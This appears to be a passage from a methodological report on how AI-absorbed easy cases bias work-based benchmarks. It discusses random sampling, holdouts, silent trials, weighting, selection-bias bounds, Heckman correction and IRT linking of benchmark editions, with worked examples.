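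METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, comes closer to measuring real work. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that this horizon was doubling about every four months, whereas earlier it had doubled every seven.

The time horizon is much less exposed to the shift in work records than a refreshed benchmark. METR runs models on its own set of test tasks, so a company that hands its easy bugs to an agent doesn't remove anything from the set. METR also estimates the horizon from a curve of success against task length, so adding long tasks, as it did in November, doesn't automatically lower the horizon the way it would lower an average score.

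Selecting tasks within a given length would still distort a model's measured horizon. Suppose a model solves five of ten eight-hour tasks, which puts its horizon at about eight hours. If the test's builders drop three of the solved tasks because every current model can do them, the model solves two of the remaining seven, or 29%, and its measured horizon falls. Choosing new tasks because current models fail them would have a similar effect. The leftover medium tickets have the same problem, except that they are grouped by difficulty instead of length.

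In late 2026, METR's reliance on estimated human times for its longest tasks is probably a bigger weakness than any shift in the mix.

Converting a time horizon into a share of work requires knowing how long a company's tasks take, which METR's curve doesn't show. Suppose that 60% of a company's tasks take less than an hour, 10% take one to two hours, and the rest take longer. When the horizon doubles from one hour to two, the model becomes able to complete only another 10% of the tasks more often than not. At a company where half of all tasks take one to two hours, the same doubling would add 50%. A company would have to measure these proportions across all the tasks it receives, not just those its staff still do.

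## How could tasks be collected so that the bias does not arise?

To test AI on all the work that comes in, a benchmark builder has to pick cases before anyone decides who will handle them. This isn't always possible, and even when it is, sometimes it isn't enough because nobody has a trustworthy answer for the cases AI handled. Lenders, payment companies and hospitals have faced similar problems for years and have tried several solutions.

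### Picking cases when they arrive

Software could give each incoming ticket a one-in-five chance of selection and save a copy of those selected before the AI replies or a manager assigns them. The tickets would then be handled as usual. At the support desk, this would yield about 200 of the month's 1,000 tickets, roughly 100 easy, 60 medium and 40 hard. Model B would score close to its true 74.5% on this sample, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. It would score 54% or 33% on the 380 tickets left for people, even though that sample is larger.

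An early copy of the ticket also leaves out any failed AI attempt, such as those in Alibaba's escalated chats. If the customer gave necessary details later, the builder could add them to the copy and leave out the AI's replies.

Tasks have to be selected at random. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that conversations with live AI systems often reach a human grader because of a complaint, a flag or a reviewer's interest. The paper simulated this with real chatbot ratings by oversampling responses that users had rejected. When graders saw 5% of the responses, the correlation between selection and rating was only 0.029, but the resulting bias was as large as that of a typical online opt-in survey.

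By the covariance formula from the ticket example, a correlation that small would move B's score by about 5.5 points if the builder took 5% of the tickets. With 50 tickets, chance alone causes an error of about 6 points, so nobody would notice the bias. With 5,000 tickets out of 100,000, the chance error falls below 1 point but the bias stays at about 5.5, so the builder would be confident in a wrong score.

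#### Cases that never arrive

*Before the Ticket* (2026) describes an assistant that answers supercomputer users' questions before they file a ticket. An evaluation built from tickets would miss every question the assistant resolves, so sampling there should start with the first message to the assistant. But no company can sample questions that people ask a public chatbot instead, as many former Stack Overflow users now seem to do.

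Suppose 300 of the support desk's customers with easy problems do this. The desk then receives 200 easy, 300 medium and 200 hard tickets, and B resolves 66% of them. That figure is correct for the desk's current intake, but it looks like a decline from last year's 74.5%. Demand can also grow. *Queue & AI* (2026) notes that long waits change people's behaviour, and so change the demand a queue receives. Faster service might therefore lead customers to report small problems they used to put up with.

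A company could survey a random group of customers about recent problems, including ones they never reported. This would give a rough idea of what is missing, but people forget small problems, and a remembered problem rarely has enough detail to become a test task.

### The selective labels problem

Saving every case doesn't help if someone's decision determines whether the outcome is observed. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases that defendant. If the judge detained someone whom an algorithm would have released, nobody can check whether the algorithm was right.

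Their method, called contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. It starts with a lenient judge, who released most defendants, so most outcomes are known. The algorithm then picks which of those released defendants it would have detained, until its release rate matches that of a stricter judge. Researchers can compare how often defendants released by the algorithm and by the stricter judge failed to return to court. The comparison is fair only if both judges received similar cases.

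A benchmark builder could do something similar by sampling from the team that uses AI least. That would work if the company assigned tickets to teams without regard to difficulty, but it would fail if the team avoided AI because its work was unusually sensitive or hard.

In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls encountering the problem at a company that made small loans. When a loan officer approved a loan that the AI would have refused, the company could check the repayment record to see who was right, but it had no such record for loans that the officer refused and the AI would have approved. Suppose officers refuse 40 of 100 applicants and the AI would have approved 15 of those 40. Anywhere from zero to 15 of those extra loans could have defaulted.

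Statistical adjustment may not fill this gap. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail on selective labels even when the data include every relevant factor. For example, if loan officers refuse every applicant of a certain kind, there are no repayment records from those applicants to adjust.

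Benchmark builders usually have an easier problem than lenders. A lender can't find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, but a support desk can have someone answer a saved ticket a month later, and a programmer can fix an old bug in an old copy of the code. Benchmark builders face the lender's problem when success depends on later events, such as whether a customer stays or a repair prevents the next outage.

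### Lending to people who would normally be refused

Some lenders have got the missing outcomes by approving a few applicants at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, which made small loans in Spain. Monedo approved 39,579 applications in the usual way and 1,967 at random, including some it would normally have rejected. A loan counted as bad if the borrower fell behind for at least three months in a row. Of the ordinary loans, 39% went bad, compared with 66% of the random ones.

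The ordinary loans therefore made the applicants, and the models that scored them, look better than they were. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, a test on previously accepted borrowers suggested that about 1% of the loans a model approved would go bad, when the true figure was 21%. Leftover support tickets cause the opposite error, because the tickets that humans still handle are the difficult ones, whereas a lender's records mostly cover safe borrowers.

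The random loans were expensive. At the usual rate, 1,967 loans would have included about 770 bad ones, but these included about 1,300.

Staff can also undermine the design. *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2007) describes an experiment at a South African lender, mainly intended to measure how loans affected borrowers. Loan officers first separated 787 applications they had only narrowly rejected from the hopeless ones. Software then randomly selected 325 of the 787 for approval, but the officers approved only 53% of these, because their pay depended partly on whether borrowers repaid. The loans they made seem to have been profitable, though much less so than the lender's ordinary loans.

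A support manager whose bonus depends on quick replies would have a similar reason to send easy tickets back to the AI. Benchmark builders should therefore keep every ticket that the draw assigned to people, even if the AI ends up answering it. Otherwise, the staff's preferences would again determine the mix of cases. The South African lender left the 705 hopeless applications out of the draw, so the experiment can't show how those applicants would have repaid.

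### A random holdout at work

The payments company Stripe applied the same idea to fraud detection. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk by Manapat, describes retraining a fraud model after a year with the same method and the same amount of data. The new model did much worse, first in testing and then in use. The main reason was that the old model had been blocking payments, so Stripe never learned which of them were fraudulent, though fraudsters had also adapted somewhat. In the summary of an earlier talk with the same title, Manapat warned that new models would become biased towards detecting the "residual fraud" that the old one missed.

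The simplest remedy is to let through a random 5% of the payments the model would block. In Manapat's invented example, the model would block 100,000 of a million payments, and the company lets 5,000 of those through. Of these, 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, which implies about 80,000 frauds among the 100,000. Another 10,000 frauds are among the payments the model would allow, so the model catches about 89% of all fraud. If the company had blocked all 100,000, it would know only about the 10,000 frauds the model missed.

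For the support desk, a random holdout would send 50 of the 1,000 tickets to people even if A could resolve them. A would have resolved about 31 of these, so staff would handle 411 tickets instead of 380, or 8% more. Most of the extra tickets are easy. If easy, medium and hard tickets take 5, 15 and 60 minutes, staff would spend about five more hours a month, an increase of 2%.

With fifty tickets, the standard error of B's score is about 6 points, and the desk would need a year of holdouts to bring it below 2. Holdouts also add proportionally more to people's workload as AI improves. With model E in use, people have only 77 tickets left, and a 5% holdout adds another 46.

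A support desk that wants only a fair set of tasks can copy tickets as they arrive instead of running a holdout. It needs a holdout if it also wants to know how people solve these cases today, how long that takes, or what happens to the customer afterwards.

#### Who bears the cost

Customers in the holdout may wait longer for an answer that the AI could have given immediately. But they may get better service, since Alibaba's customers gave lower ratings to chats that the AI handled alone. The company is choosing at random who gets which service, which could do real harm in urgent cases such as a stolen bank card.

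Stripe reduced its costs by letting through more of the payments near the model's cut-off, where the model was least sure, and very few of those that were almost certainly fraudulent. A support desk could also hold back urgent tickets less often than others. It would have to record each ticket's chance of being held back, because the builder later needs those chances to weight the tickets. Very small chances can make the results unstable. A payment that had a one-in-10,000 chance of getting through stands for 10,000 payments, so Stripe's figures jumped whenever one entered or left the 90-day period it was measuring.

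The draw should also assign whole problems rather than single messages. Manapat gives the example of a fraudster who tries the same card ten times, and says Stripe should either allow or block the whole session. Similarly, a customer in the support desk's holdout should stay with people until the problem is over. Otherwise, a slow human reply may lead the customer to open a second ticket that the AI answers.

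People may also refuse to work without AI, as METR found when developers withheld tasks from its experiment. An office worker assigned a "no AI" ticket can still use a chatbot, and the company may never find out.

Even people who follow the rule no longer work as they did before AI. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits to clinics in Nairobi, where about half the clinicians had a tool that checked their notes and warned of possible errors. During the study, the share of these clinicians' visits that set off a serious warning on the first check fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that they had learned to avoid the errors. A holdout measures how people work after months alongside AI, so their answers and the time they take may differ from those in older records.

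### Running the AI silently

An AI system can also work on a case while a person handles it, without anyone acting on the AI's output. In medicine, *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* calls this silent evaluation. Researchers test the model on new patients as they come in, but it does not affect their care.

Nobody has yet measured the covariance that determines the bias, but the support desk could calculate it by running both A and B on every incoming ticket. The desk could also test both models on tickets that staff keep for legal or security reasons. This is possible because, as D'Amour notes, researchers can run an AI system on a case that someone else has already decided, but they can't observe how a loan officer who had help would have decided the same case without it.

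If the company silently runs B on only the tickets that people are handling, the same bias remains. To avoid it, the company has to run B on all incoming tickets, a random sample of them, or a random holdout.

Grading is difficult too. *The silent trial* reports a test of a model that looked for a kidney blockage in ultrasound images. The test counted the blockage as present if the patient had surgery, but surgery also depends on the patient's wishes, the surgeon's judgement and changing guidelines. The model could therefore be marked wrong when it was right about the kidney. Similarly, if a support worker offers a voucher and the silent AI proposes a refund, both answers may be acceptable, so someone has to judge each on its merits instead of checking whether they match.

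Conversations are another problem for silent runs, because the customer replies to the person and not to the AI. After the first message, the AI can only suggest the next reply in a conversation that the person is leading. Silent runs suit tasks such as fixing a bug, where the AI can work alone in a copy of the code. An agent that can issue refunds needs a copy of the payment system, or the customer might be refunded twice.

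Hospitals' experience suggests that companies wouldn't all run such tests the same way. *Artificial intelligence in context* calls silent trials under-used, and Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that how researchers conduct them and measure success varies hugely.

### Putting absorbed cases back

If a company has records of the cases AI completed, a builder can add them back to the benchmark in their original proportion. A test of 100 tickets from the support desk would have 62 that A completed and 38 that people handled. The main work would be finding a correct answer for each of the 62.

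The AI's own answer isn't reliable enough to use as a reference solution. Suppose a tenth of the 620 tickets that A closed had wrong answers, and the builder used A's answers as the reference solutions for those tickets in a test covering the whole month. A model that answered every ticket correctly would then score only 94%. The errors would also favour A and related models, which are the most likely to repeat A's mistakes.

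A builder also cannot rely on the ticket's status. *AskALCF* (2026), which describes a support system for supercomputer users, found the status field an unreliable sign of the outcome and recommends sorting tickets again by their content. Software can do part of this sorting. The paper's first analysis of 2,174 AI answers left 41.4% without a diagnosis of what, if anything, had gone wrong, and a revised version left 14.2%. A builder with similar results would still need a person to review about one answer in seven.

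Human answers need checking as well. *Before the Ticket* found that staff had solved some old tickets by taking an action the assistant had no power to take, and that the answers to others had been true for only an afternoon. It rewrote the first kind as advice on how to request the action and deleted the second. Support staff are now rating the original human answers alongside answers from four AI systems, without being told which is which. Benchmark builders could use the same blind rating to choose reference solutions.

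AI graders are cheaper than human graders, but they may not be independent of the AI used to do the work. In the Nairobi study, physicians found 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the AI tool. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did the grading, it found 22% fewer. The tool ran on GPT-4o, also from OpenAI. GPT-4.1 may have detected errors that the physicians missed, or it may have scored work higher when it followed a related model's advice.

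Nobody can establish the right answer for some cases. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) is about predicting neurological recovery, where a treatment decision can make it impossible to learn how a patient would have done. Experts estimate the outcome instead, and the researchers evaluate these uncertain cases separately from the certain ones. A benchmark could also report restored cases separately, so readers can see how much a score depends on the checkers' judgement.

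De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using cases on which experts consistently agree. That could save work on simple tickets, where another checker would add little. The method fails if the experts share a mistaken belief.

### Recording who did what

All these designs depend on a record of how the company handled each case. Stripe logged every payment's score, its chance of being allowed through, what the model would have done and what the company did. For a support ticket, the record would also need the original text, the AI model's version, each handover between AI and people, and the routing rule in force that day.

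The rule matters because identical requests can have different outcomes. *Route Before Response* (Cao, Mao et al., 2026) describes a routing system for customer service at financial institutions. A language model proposes a service, and ordinary code then checks the proposal against numbered versions of the company's rules. In one example, two customers make the same request about the same investment, and the system carries out one request but rejects the other because that customer lacks permission. A task builder who had only the text of the requests would see two equally difficult cases and no reason for the different outcomes.

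The system logs the proposal, the rule and the customer's status, so engineers can replay each decision later without rerunning the language model. A benchmark builder could use such a log to work out which kinds of ticket went to AI each month and when that changed.

Many workplaces have no such rule to record. Programmers decide task by task whether to ask an agent, partly out of habit or mood, and public code records often don't show that AI took part. Logging also has to start early, because a company can have someone answer a saved ticket a year later but can't recover routing decisions it didn't record.

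### Records that companies can't keep

The most useful records are often the most private. Support tickets contain names, account numbers and health details, and bug reports can contain passwords. Kozodoi and colleagues acknowledge that their correction requires lenders to store data about rejected applicants, which raises difficult questions about privacy and consumer protection.

Removing names is harder than it seems. In *Before the Ticket*, tickets that looked fully pseudonymised still contained thousands of usernames. A model trained on those tickets could learn the usernames and repeat them.

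Instead of using real requests, Cao and colleagues wrote 600 artificial cases based on recurring patterns in confidential requests at a financial institution, and three of its engineers reviewed them. This protects customers and preserves the kinds of problem they have, but the cases aren't a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often each kind occurs. A company could count its real requests of each kind first, then write artificial cases in the same proportions. It could also keep the real requests, test new models on them internally and publish only the scores, but outsiders would then have to trust its sampling and grading.

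### Does anyone do this?

In 2025 and 2026, no company or benchmark team appears to have published a real-work test of AI that samples randomly from all incoming tasks or uses a random holdout. Some companies may run such tests privately.

The closest published practice is OpenAI's. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and have a new model write the next reply. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* reported that the company had begun using the method before releases. The method estimates how often a new model will behave badly, but doesn't grade whether the model can do the user's work.

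The same method could test ability, since the saved conversations include requests that the old model handled well. It would still miss work that people never brought to the AI. In longer conversations, the user's later messages respond to the old model's replies, so the new model would inherit some of the old one's mistakes.

Builders who refresh benchmarks now tend to do the opposite. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* recommends frequent updates in which builders fix faulty tasks, drop those that models have saturated, and take ideas for new ones from agents' failures in real use. Builders who follow this advice deliberately remove easy cases, as CursorBench's builders may also have done.

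## Can a biased benchmark be corrected afterwards?

Correcting an existing benchmark requires statistical methods. Some give more weight to the kinds of case that have become scarce, while others measure how much harder one edition is than the last. Weighting works only if the remaining cases of each kind resemble the missing ones, which is doubtful when the missing cases are the ones AI can solve.

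### Giving scarce cases more weight

Inverse-probability weighting weights each case by one divided by its chance of reaching the record. At the support desk, 50 of the 500 easy tickets reached people, a 10% chance, so each gets a weight of 10 and stands for itself and nine easy tickets that model A resolved. Medium tickets had a 50% chance and get a weight of 2. Hard tickets had a 90% chance and get a weight of 1.11.

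| Band | Tickets in the record | Weight | Tickets they stand for | B's weighted successes, if independent | B's weighted successes, if B solves all that A did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 10 | 500 | 47.5 × 10 = 475 | 25 × 10 = 250 |
| Medium | 150 | 2 | 300 | 105 × 2 = 210 | 60 × 2 = 120 |
| Hard | 180 | 1.11 | 200 | 54 × 1.11 = 60 | 40 × 1.11 = 44 |
| Total | 380 | | 1,000 | 745 (74.5%) | 414 (41%) |

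If B's successes are independent of A's within each band, weighting raises B's score from 54% to the true 74.5%. If B resolves everything A did, weighting only raises the score from 33% to 41%. B resolves half of the easy tickets in the record, so the calculation assumes that it would also resolve half of the 450 that A took, when it would resolve all of them. *Using instruments for selection to adjust for selection bias in Mendelian randomization* explains that the standard method requires selection to be as good as random among similar cases.

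Using finer labels to correct the bias creates another problem. The better the labels predict which tasks AI will handle, the fewer cases of some kinds remain to represent the ones it handled. Suppose the desk could divide its medium tickets into 150 that A always resolves and 150 that it always fails. None of the first 150 would ever reach a person, so there would be no tickets of that kind to weight.

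Weighting also makes a sample less informative, because a few cases can decide much of the result. A common rule of thumb estimates the equivalent number of equally weighted cases by squaring the sum of the weights and dividing by the sum of the squared weights. For the 380 tickets, the weights add up to 1,000 and the squared weights to 50 × 10² + 150 × 2² + 180 × 1.11², or about 5,822, so the sample carries roughly as much information as 172 equally weighted tickets. The rule assumes that results vary equally in every band, which is too pessimistic here if A's and B's successes are independent. In that case, B resolves nearly every easy ticket, and 50 of them are enough to establish that, so the standard error is about 2 points rather than the 3.3 that 172 tickets would suggest.

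Weights from real data can be more extreme. *Observed Clinical and Operational Factors Are Associated with Biomarker Test Utilization* applied the method to hospital records in which only some patients had received certain blood tests. For CK-MB, a marker of heart damage, the 4,608 tested episodes carried only as much information after weighting as 1,363 equally weighted ones, and one episode had a weight of nearly 36. Weighting raised the estimated positivity rate from 8.01% to 11.06%. Capping the most extreme weights, a common precaution, lowered it to 8.61%, so most of the correction depended on a few heavily weighted episodes.

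The builder also has to know each case's chance of reaching the record. If the desk believed that 5% of easy tickets reached people when the true figure was 10%, each would get a weight of 20 instead of 10. With independent successes, B's estimated score would be 81%. In *Contextualizing selection bias in Mendelian randomization*, Gkatzionis and Burgess (2018) simulated this problem for genetic studies. Weighting reduced the bias when they modelled the chances correctly, but it could make a moderate bias worse when their model was wrong. A company can estimate the chances from its logs, but nobody counts the bugs in public code that agents fix before anyone reports them.

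### When a kind of case has disappeared

Weighting requires every kind of case to have some chance of reaching the record, a condition statisticians call overlap or positivity. If A resolved all 500 easy tickets, the record would contain none to weight. Very small chances also cause problems. In the hospital records, 626 episodes had an estimated chance below 1% of including a test called BNP, and only three of them included it, so those three would have to represent all 626. *Inverse-Probability-Weighted Wavelet Estimation of Regression Derivatives Under Missing-at-Random Responses* warns that without overlap, the error can grow without limit and the observed cases may not determine the answer.

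If a benchmark has no easy tickets, running the model on it more often won't show whether the model has improved on easy tickets. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, treat a benchmark as a set of points on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1. They prove that the benchmark may completely miss an improvement confined to a stretch of the scale no wider than the largest gap between tasks, however many times testers repeat the run.

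The builder can still give upper and lower bounds on the average outcome. Manski (1989), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, showed that this is possible even when selection has hidden some outcomes, as long as outcomes have a known minimum and maximum. *Mostly Unidentified?* (2019), a post on an econometrics blog, explains that these worst-case bounds come from filling in every missing outcome with the minimum, then with the maximum.

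Suppose that A resolved all the easy tickets and that B's successes on the others were independent of A's. Weighting would still show that B resolves 270 of the 500 medium and hard tickets, but B's score on the whole intake could be anywhere from 27%, if it failed every easy ticket, to 77%, if it resolved them all.

The builder can also put bounds on a score without assuming anything about the tickets within a band. In the original example, if B resolves everything A did, it resolves 125 of the 380 tickets in the record. The builder doesn't know how B would do on the other 620, so B's score on the intake could be anywhere from 12.5% to 74.5%. The true score here is the upper limit. The range is always as wide as the share of cases that AI absorbed, so it becomes less useful as more work is automated. With model E in use, it would span 92 percentage points.

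The range narrows if we assume that B does at least as well on the absorbed tickets as on the leftovers, where it scores 33%. Its intake score must then be between 33% and 74.5%. The assumption is plausible where people give AI the tasks that suit it, but less so where they route cases by legal risk.

### Returning to an earlier case mix

A benchmark builder who doesn't know how today's cases were routed may still know what share of the work each kind of case made up before AI. The builder can then weight each kind by its old share divided by its new one.

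In the Stack Overflow sample, basic questions fell from 33.5% of the total to 6.7%, so each remaining one would get a weight of about 5. Intermediate questions would get a weight of about 1.5, and advanced ones just over 0.25. With B's invented success rates, this weighting would raise B's score from 49% back to 73%. By the same rule of thumb as before, 1,000 weighted questions would give about as much information as 400 unweighted ones.

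This method combines new tasks with an old mix, so it can estimate how much of the old work a model can do without using tasks whose answers the model has memorised. It doesn't correct for selection within bands. At the support desk, the mix of incoming tickets hasn't changed, so the weights are unchanged and B still scores only 41% if it resolves everything A did.

Reweighting to the old mix also removes real changes in the work. Questions about OpenAI's programming interface were almost absent from the old mix, so they would get almost no weight, even though programmers now need the answers. The old record may also be incomplete. At Alibaba, a simple chatbot had already filtered customers' problems before the AI agent arrived. The labels must also mean the same thing in both periods. If a newer grader uses "basic" for what an older one called "intermediate", the weights will be wrong.

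#### Is the mismatch large enough to change a ranking?

Sometimes a buyer only needs to know which model is better. Sun and colleagues measure the difference between two case mixes as the average distance cases would have to move along the difficulty scale to turn one mix into the other. If easy tickets are at 0, medium ones at 0.5 and hard ones at 1, the desk's intake and its leftovers are 0.32 apart.

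They prove that the error in the gap between two models is at most this distance multiplied by the steepest rate at which the gap changes with difficulty. For example, B leads an unrelated model with A's success rates by 5 points on easy tickets and by 20 on medium and hard ones. The lead grows by 15 points over half of the difficulty scale, a rate of 30 points over the whole scale, so the error is at most 0.32 × 30, or 9.6 points. B's true lead of 12.5 points is larger than that, so B must also lead on the leftovers, and it does, by 54% to 36%.

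The proof assumes that a model's success on a task depends only on the task's difficulty. It therefore doesn't cover the penalty for A and closely related models, which arises because the test was filled with tasks that they in particular had failed.

Sun and colleagues also examined 25 popular benchmarks. Most had no real case mix to compare with, so the researchers used an even spread of difficulty as a neutral reference. Ten were at least 0.10 away from that reference. Those ten may still suit their purpose, since real work is unlikely to be evenly spread either.

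### Heckman's selection model

In 1979 the economist James Heckman published a correction for selection that depends on something the analyst can't see. A typical use is estimating what people could earn when wages are known only for those who have jobs. One equation predicts whether a case enters the record, and another predicts its outcome. If unseen factors affect both, the recorded outcomes follow this pattern:

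average recorded outcome = outcome predicted from the case's features + k × λ

The quantity λ, called the inverse Mills ratio, is larger for cases that were less likely to enter the record. It is about 0.20 for the desk's hard tickets, which had a 90% chance of entering, 0.80 for medium tickets, and 1.75 for easy tickets, which had a 10% chance. An easy ticket that still reached a person was probably unusual in some way that its label doesn't capture. The analyst estimates k from the data. It would be negative here if the unseen features that made A fail also made tickets harder for B.

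Researchers have often misapplied the method. *Is the Magic Still There?* (Bushway, Johnson and Slocum, 2007) reviewed 25 articles in the journal *Criminology* that used some form of it and found important errors in the vast majority. A common error was applying it to yes-or-no outcomes, although its second equation is meant for continuous quantities such as the length of a prison sentence. Correcting benchmarks built from work records could lead to the same error, because most of them grade each task as pass or fail.

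A reliable correction also needs a variable that affects whether a case enters the record but doesn't directly affect its outcome. Only four of the 25 articles used a potentially valid one. Without such a variable, λ depends on the same features that predict the outcome. At the support desk, λ has one value for each difficulty band, so the data can't separate the effect of selection from the effect of the band. Puhani (2000), in *The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique*, surveys simulation studies and strongly recommends checking for this kind of problem before choosing a method.

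An AI outage might provide the missing variable, because it sends tickets to people regardless of difficulty. But if outages happen independently of the tickets, the tickets that arrive during an outage are already a fair sample, and the builder can test models on them without Heckman's equations.

The usual version also assumes that the unseen factors follow a joint normal distribution, the two-variable form of the bell curve. A fixed routing rule, or a rule that passes on whatever A fails to solve, may produce a very different pattern. The analyst also needs the features of the absorbed cases to estimate the first equation, and can't estimate it in the usual way if a chatbot leaves no record of the questions it answers.

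### Linking editions through shared tasks

Exam boards have to compare candidates who took different papers. They can repeat some questions, called anchor items, to tell whether this year's candidates are stronger or this year's paper is easier.

Suppose two editions of a benchmark share some tasks. Model A solves 60% of the shared tasks and model B solves 75%. B solves 50% of the new tasks, which A has not attempted. Item response theory relates a system's chance of solving a task to the system's ability and the task's difficulty. In its simplest model, the odds of success are ability divided by difficulty.

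If all the tasks in each group are equally difficult, A's odds on the shared tasks are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and B's are 75 to 25, or 3. B's odds on the new tasks are 50 to 50, or 1, so those tasks must be three times as difficult. A's expected odds on them are then 0.5, a score of 33%. B's 50% on the new tasks is therefore a better result than A's 60% on the shared ones.

Leaked anchors make this link inaccurate. Suppose B has memorised the answers to a fifth of the shared tasks. It solves all of these and 75% of the others, which gives it 80% overall, or odds of 4. Because B solves half of the new tasks, or odds of 1, they now seem four times as difficult as the shared ones. Any later model that solves half of the new tasks will then be estimated to solve 80% of the shared ones, when the right figure is 75%, even if it never saw the leaked answers.

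Leaks are particularly damaging because they all make the anchors look easier. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) treats faults that all point in the same direction as the worst case in its simulations of anchor prompts used to compare languages. Private anchors reduce the risk, but a task that is useful for comparing several editions has had several years to leak.

Habba, Itzhak and colleagues tested the approach on AI benchmarks in *Growing Pains*. They kept the estimated difficulties of the anchor questions fixed while adding one dataset at a time. With 100 anchors per dataset, they predicted models' full scores to within 2 to 3 percentage points, and the error didn't build up as they added more datasets. The anchors had to cover the full range of difficulty, and on one of the two collections, the results became reliable only with roughly 100 reference models.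 The experiment used existing datasets in random order, so it didn't test what happens when anchors leak or when AI use makes each new set of tasks harder.

#### Using old models as the link

A tester can run an unchanged copy of an old AI model on every edition of a benchmark, which exam boards can't do with people because people learn between exams. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) links sets of questions this way, by having the same models answer all of them. The editions then don't need to share any tasks, but the models used for linking should be older than all of the tasks.

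The model that did the routing is a bad choice of link model, because the new test contains tasks it failed. The other link models must be neither too weak nor too strong. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) notes that estimates become imprecise when too few tasks are near the limit of a model's ability. If an old model scores 0% on two new editions, testers can't tell from its scores which is harder. They would have to add newer link models from time to time and compare editions through a chain of models.

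### Chaining one edition to the next

Price statisticians do something similar when people's shopping changes. Suppose a basket of goods costs £100 in 2024 and £103 in 2025. A new basket, with some of the goods replaced, costs £200 in 2025 and £204 in 2026. Prices rose by 3% and then by 2%, so an index that starts at 100 reaches 103 and then about 105. The statisticians don't have to compare the two baskets directly, because they price both in 2025.

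A benchmark chain would link neighbouring editions through models that testers have run on both. If model B has 1.5 times model A's odds of success on the first edition, and model C has 1.5 times B's odds on the second, then C's odds are 2.25 times A's. If A scored 50% on the first edition, C's estimated score on it would be 69%.

Errors accumulate along the chain. If each link has an independent random error of about 5%, the total is off by roughly 17% after twelve monthly links. If every link is 5% too high, the total is 80% too high. AI use could cause this second kind of error, because if each edition consists of tasks the linking model failed, every link exaggerates how much better the next model is.

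*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's time horizon, using the seven models with results on both. When the horizon doubled on the old version, it grew about 2.3-fold on the new one, with a 95% confidence interval from just over 2 to about 2.6. Joining the two series without an adjustment could therefore make progress appear to speed up. Seven models were enough to reliably detect a mismatch of about 25%, but Costa estimates that detecting a 10% mismatch would take about 31 models.

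### Would a common scale reveal the shift?

Some researchers now link dozens of benchmarks at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this approach and, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, now combines 41 benchmarks. Its central formula is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

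A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet's capability to 130 and GPT-5's to 150.

The index may reveal a change in case mix, depending on how a refreshed benchmark enters the data. If each edition counts as a separate benchmark and enough models have results on both the old and new editions, a harder edition will get a higher difficulty. The index would then show that the tasks had become harder, but not whether AI had taken over the easy cases, the intake had changed, or the builder had chosen harder tasks.

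Treating all editions as one benchmark can make the shift in difficulty look like slower progress. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 should score 88%. If later editions have a difficulty of 140, the same model scores 73%. Someone who still uses 130 would infer a capability of 140 from that score, which is too low by 10 points, or half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Results on other benchmarks would correct some of this error.

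The index can't account for the mix of questions within an edition because its inputs are average scores. Ho and colleagues used averages because results for individual questions aren't available for many benchmarks, and they suggest using question-level results in future work.

The comparison over time also depends on models that have results on both old and new benchmarks. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the expected scores unchanged, so if no model had results on both an old group of benchmarks and a new one, nobody could tell from the scores how much harder the new group was.

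*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) builds a similar scale from benchmark results published by the testing company Artificial Analysis, with a safeguard against hidden changes. It treats a benchmark as a new version when more than half of the models scored on two consecutive dates have different scores and the median change is at least one percentage point. This rule would catch a change of tasks if testers reran the old models, but not if they kept the old scores and ran only new models on the new tasks.

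Agreement between several measures may not rule out bias either. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that benchmarks depend substantially on the models of their time. It suggests, without demonstrating it, that the apparent acceleration of AI progress in 2024 in both Epoch's index and METR's time horizon could therefore come from a shared measurement error. If AI use makes many work-based benchmarks harder at the same time, they could similarly all show a slowdown that isn't real.

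Rating tasks without looking at which models solve them can reduce this dependence. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) proposes difficulty scales that don't depend on which models are tested. If every edition were rated this way, the ratings could reveal a shift even if nobody had rerun the old models. It would still be necessary to check whether the raters, human or AI, had changed how they apply the scale.

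### What a benchmark report should disclose

Costa recommends that AI forecasts state which version of a benchmark they use, how its tasks have changed, and how they link one version to another. Benchmarks built from work records need further information.

| What the builder discloses | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| How many cases of each kind arrived, and how many reached the record | Inverse-probability weighting |
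| The share of the intake missing from the record | Upper and lower bounds |
| The case mix before AI adoption, measured with the same labels | Reweighting to the earlier mix |
| Each model's result on each task, with the task's date and difficulty rating | Reweighting by outsiders, and estimates of task difficulty |
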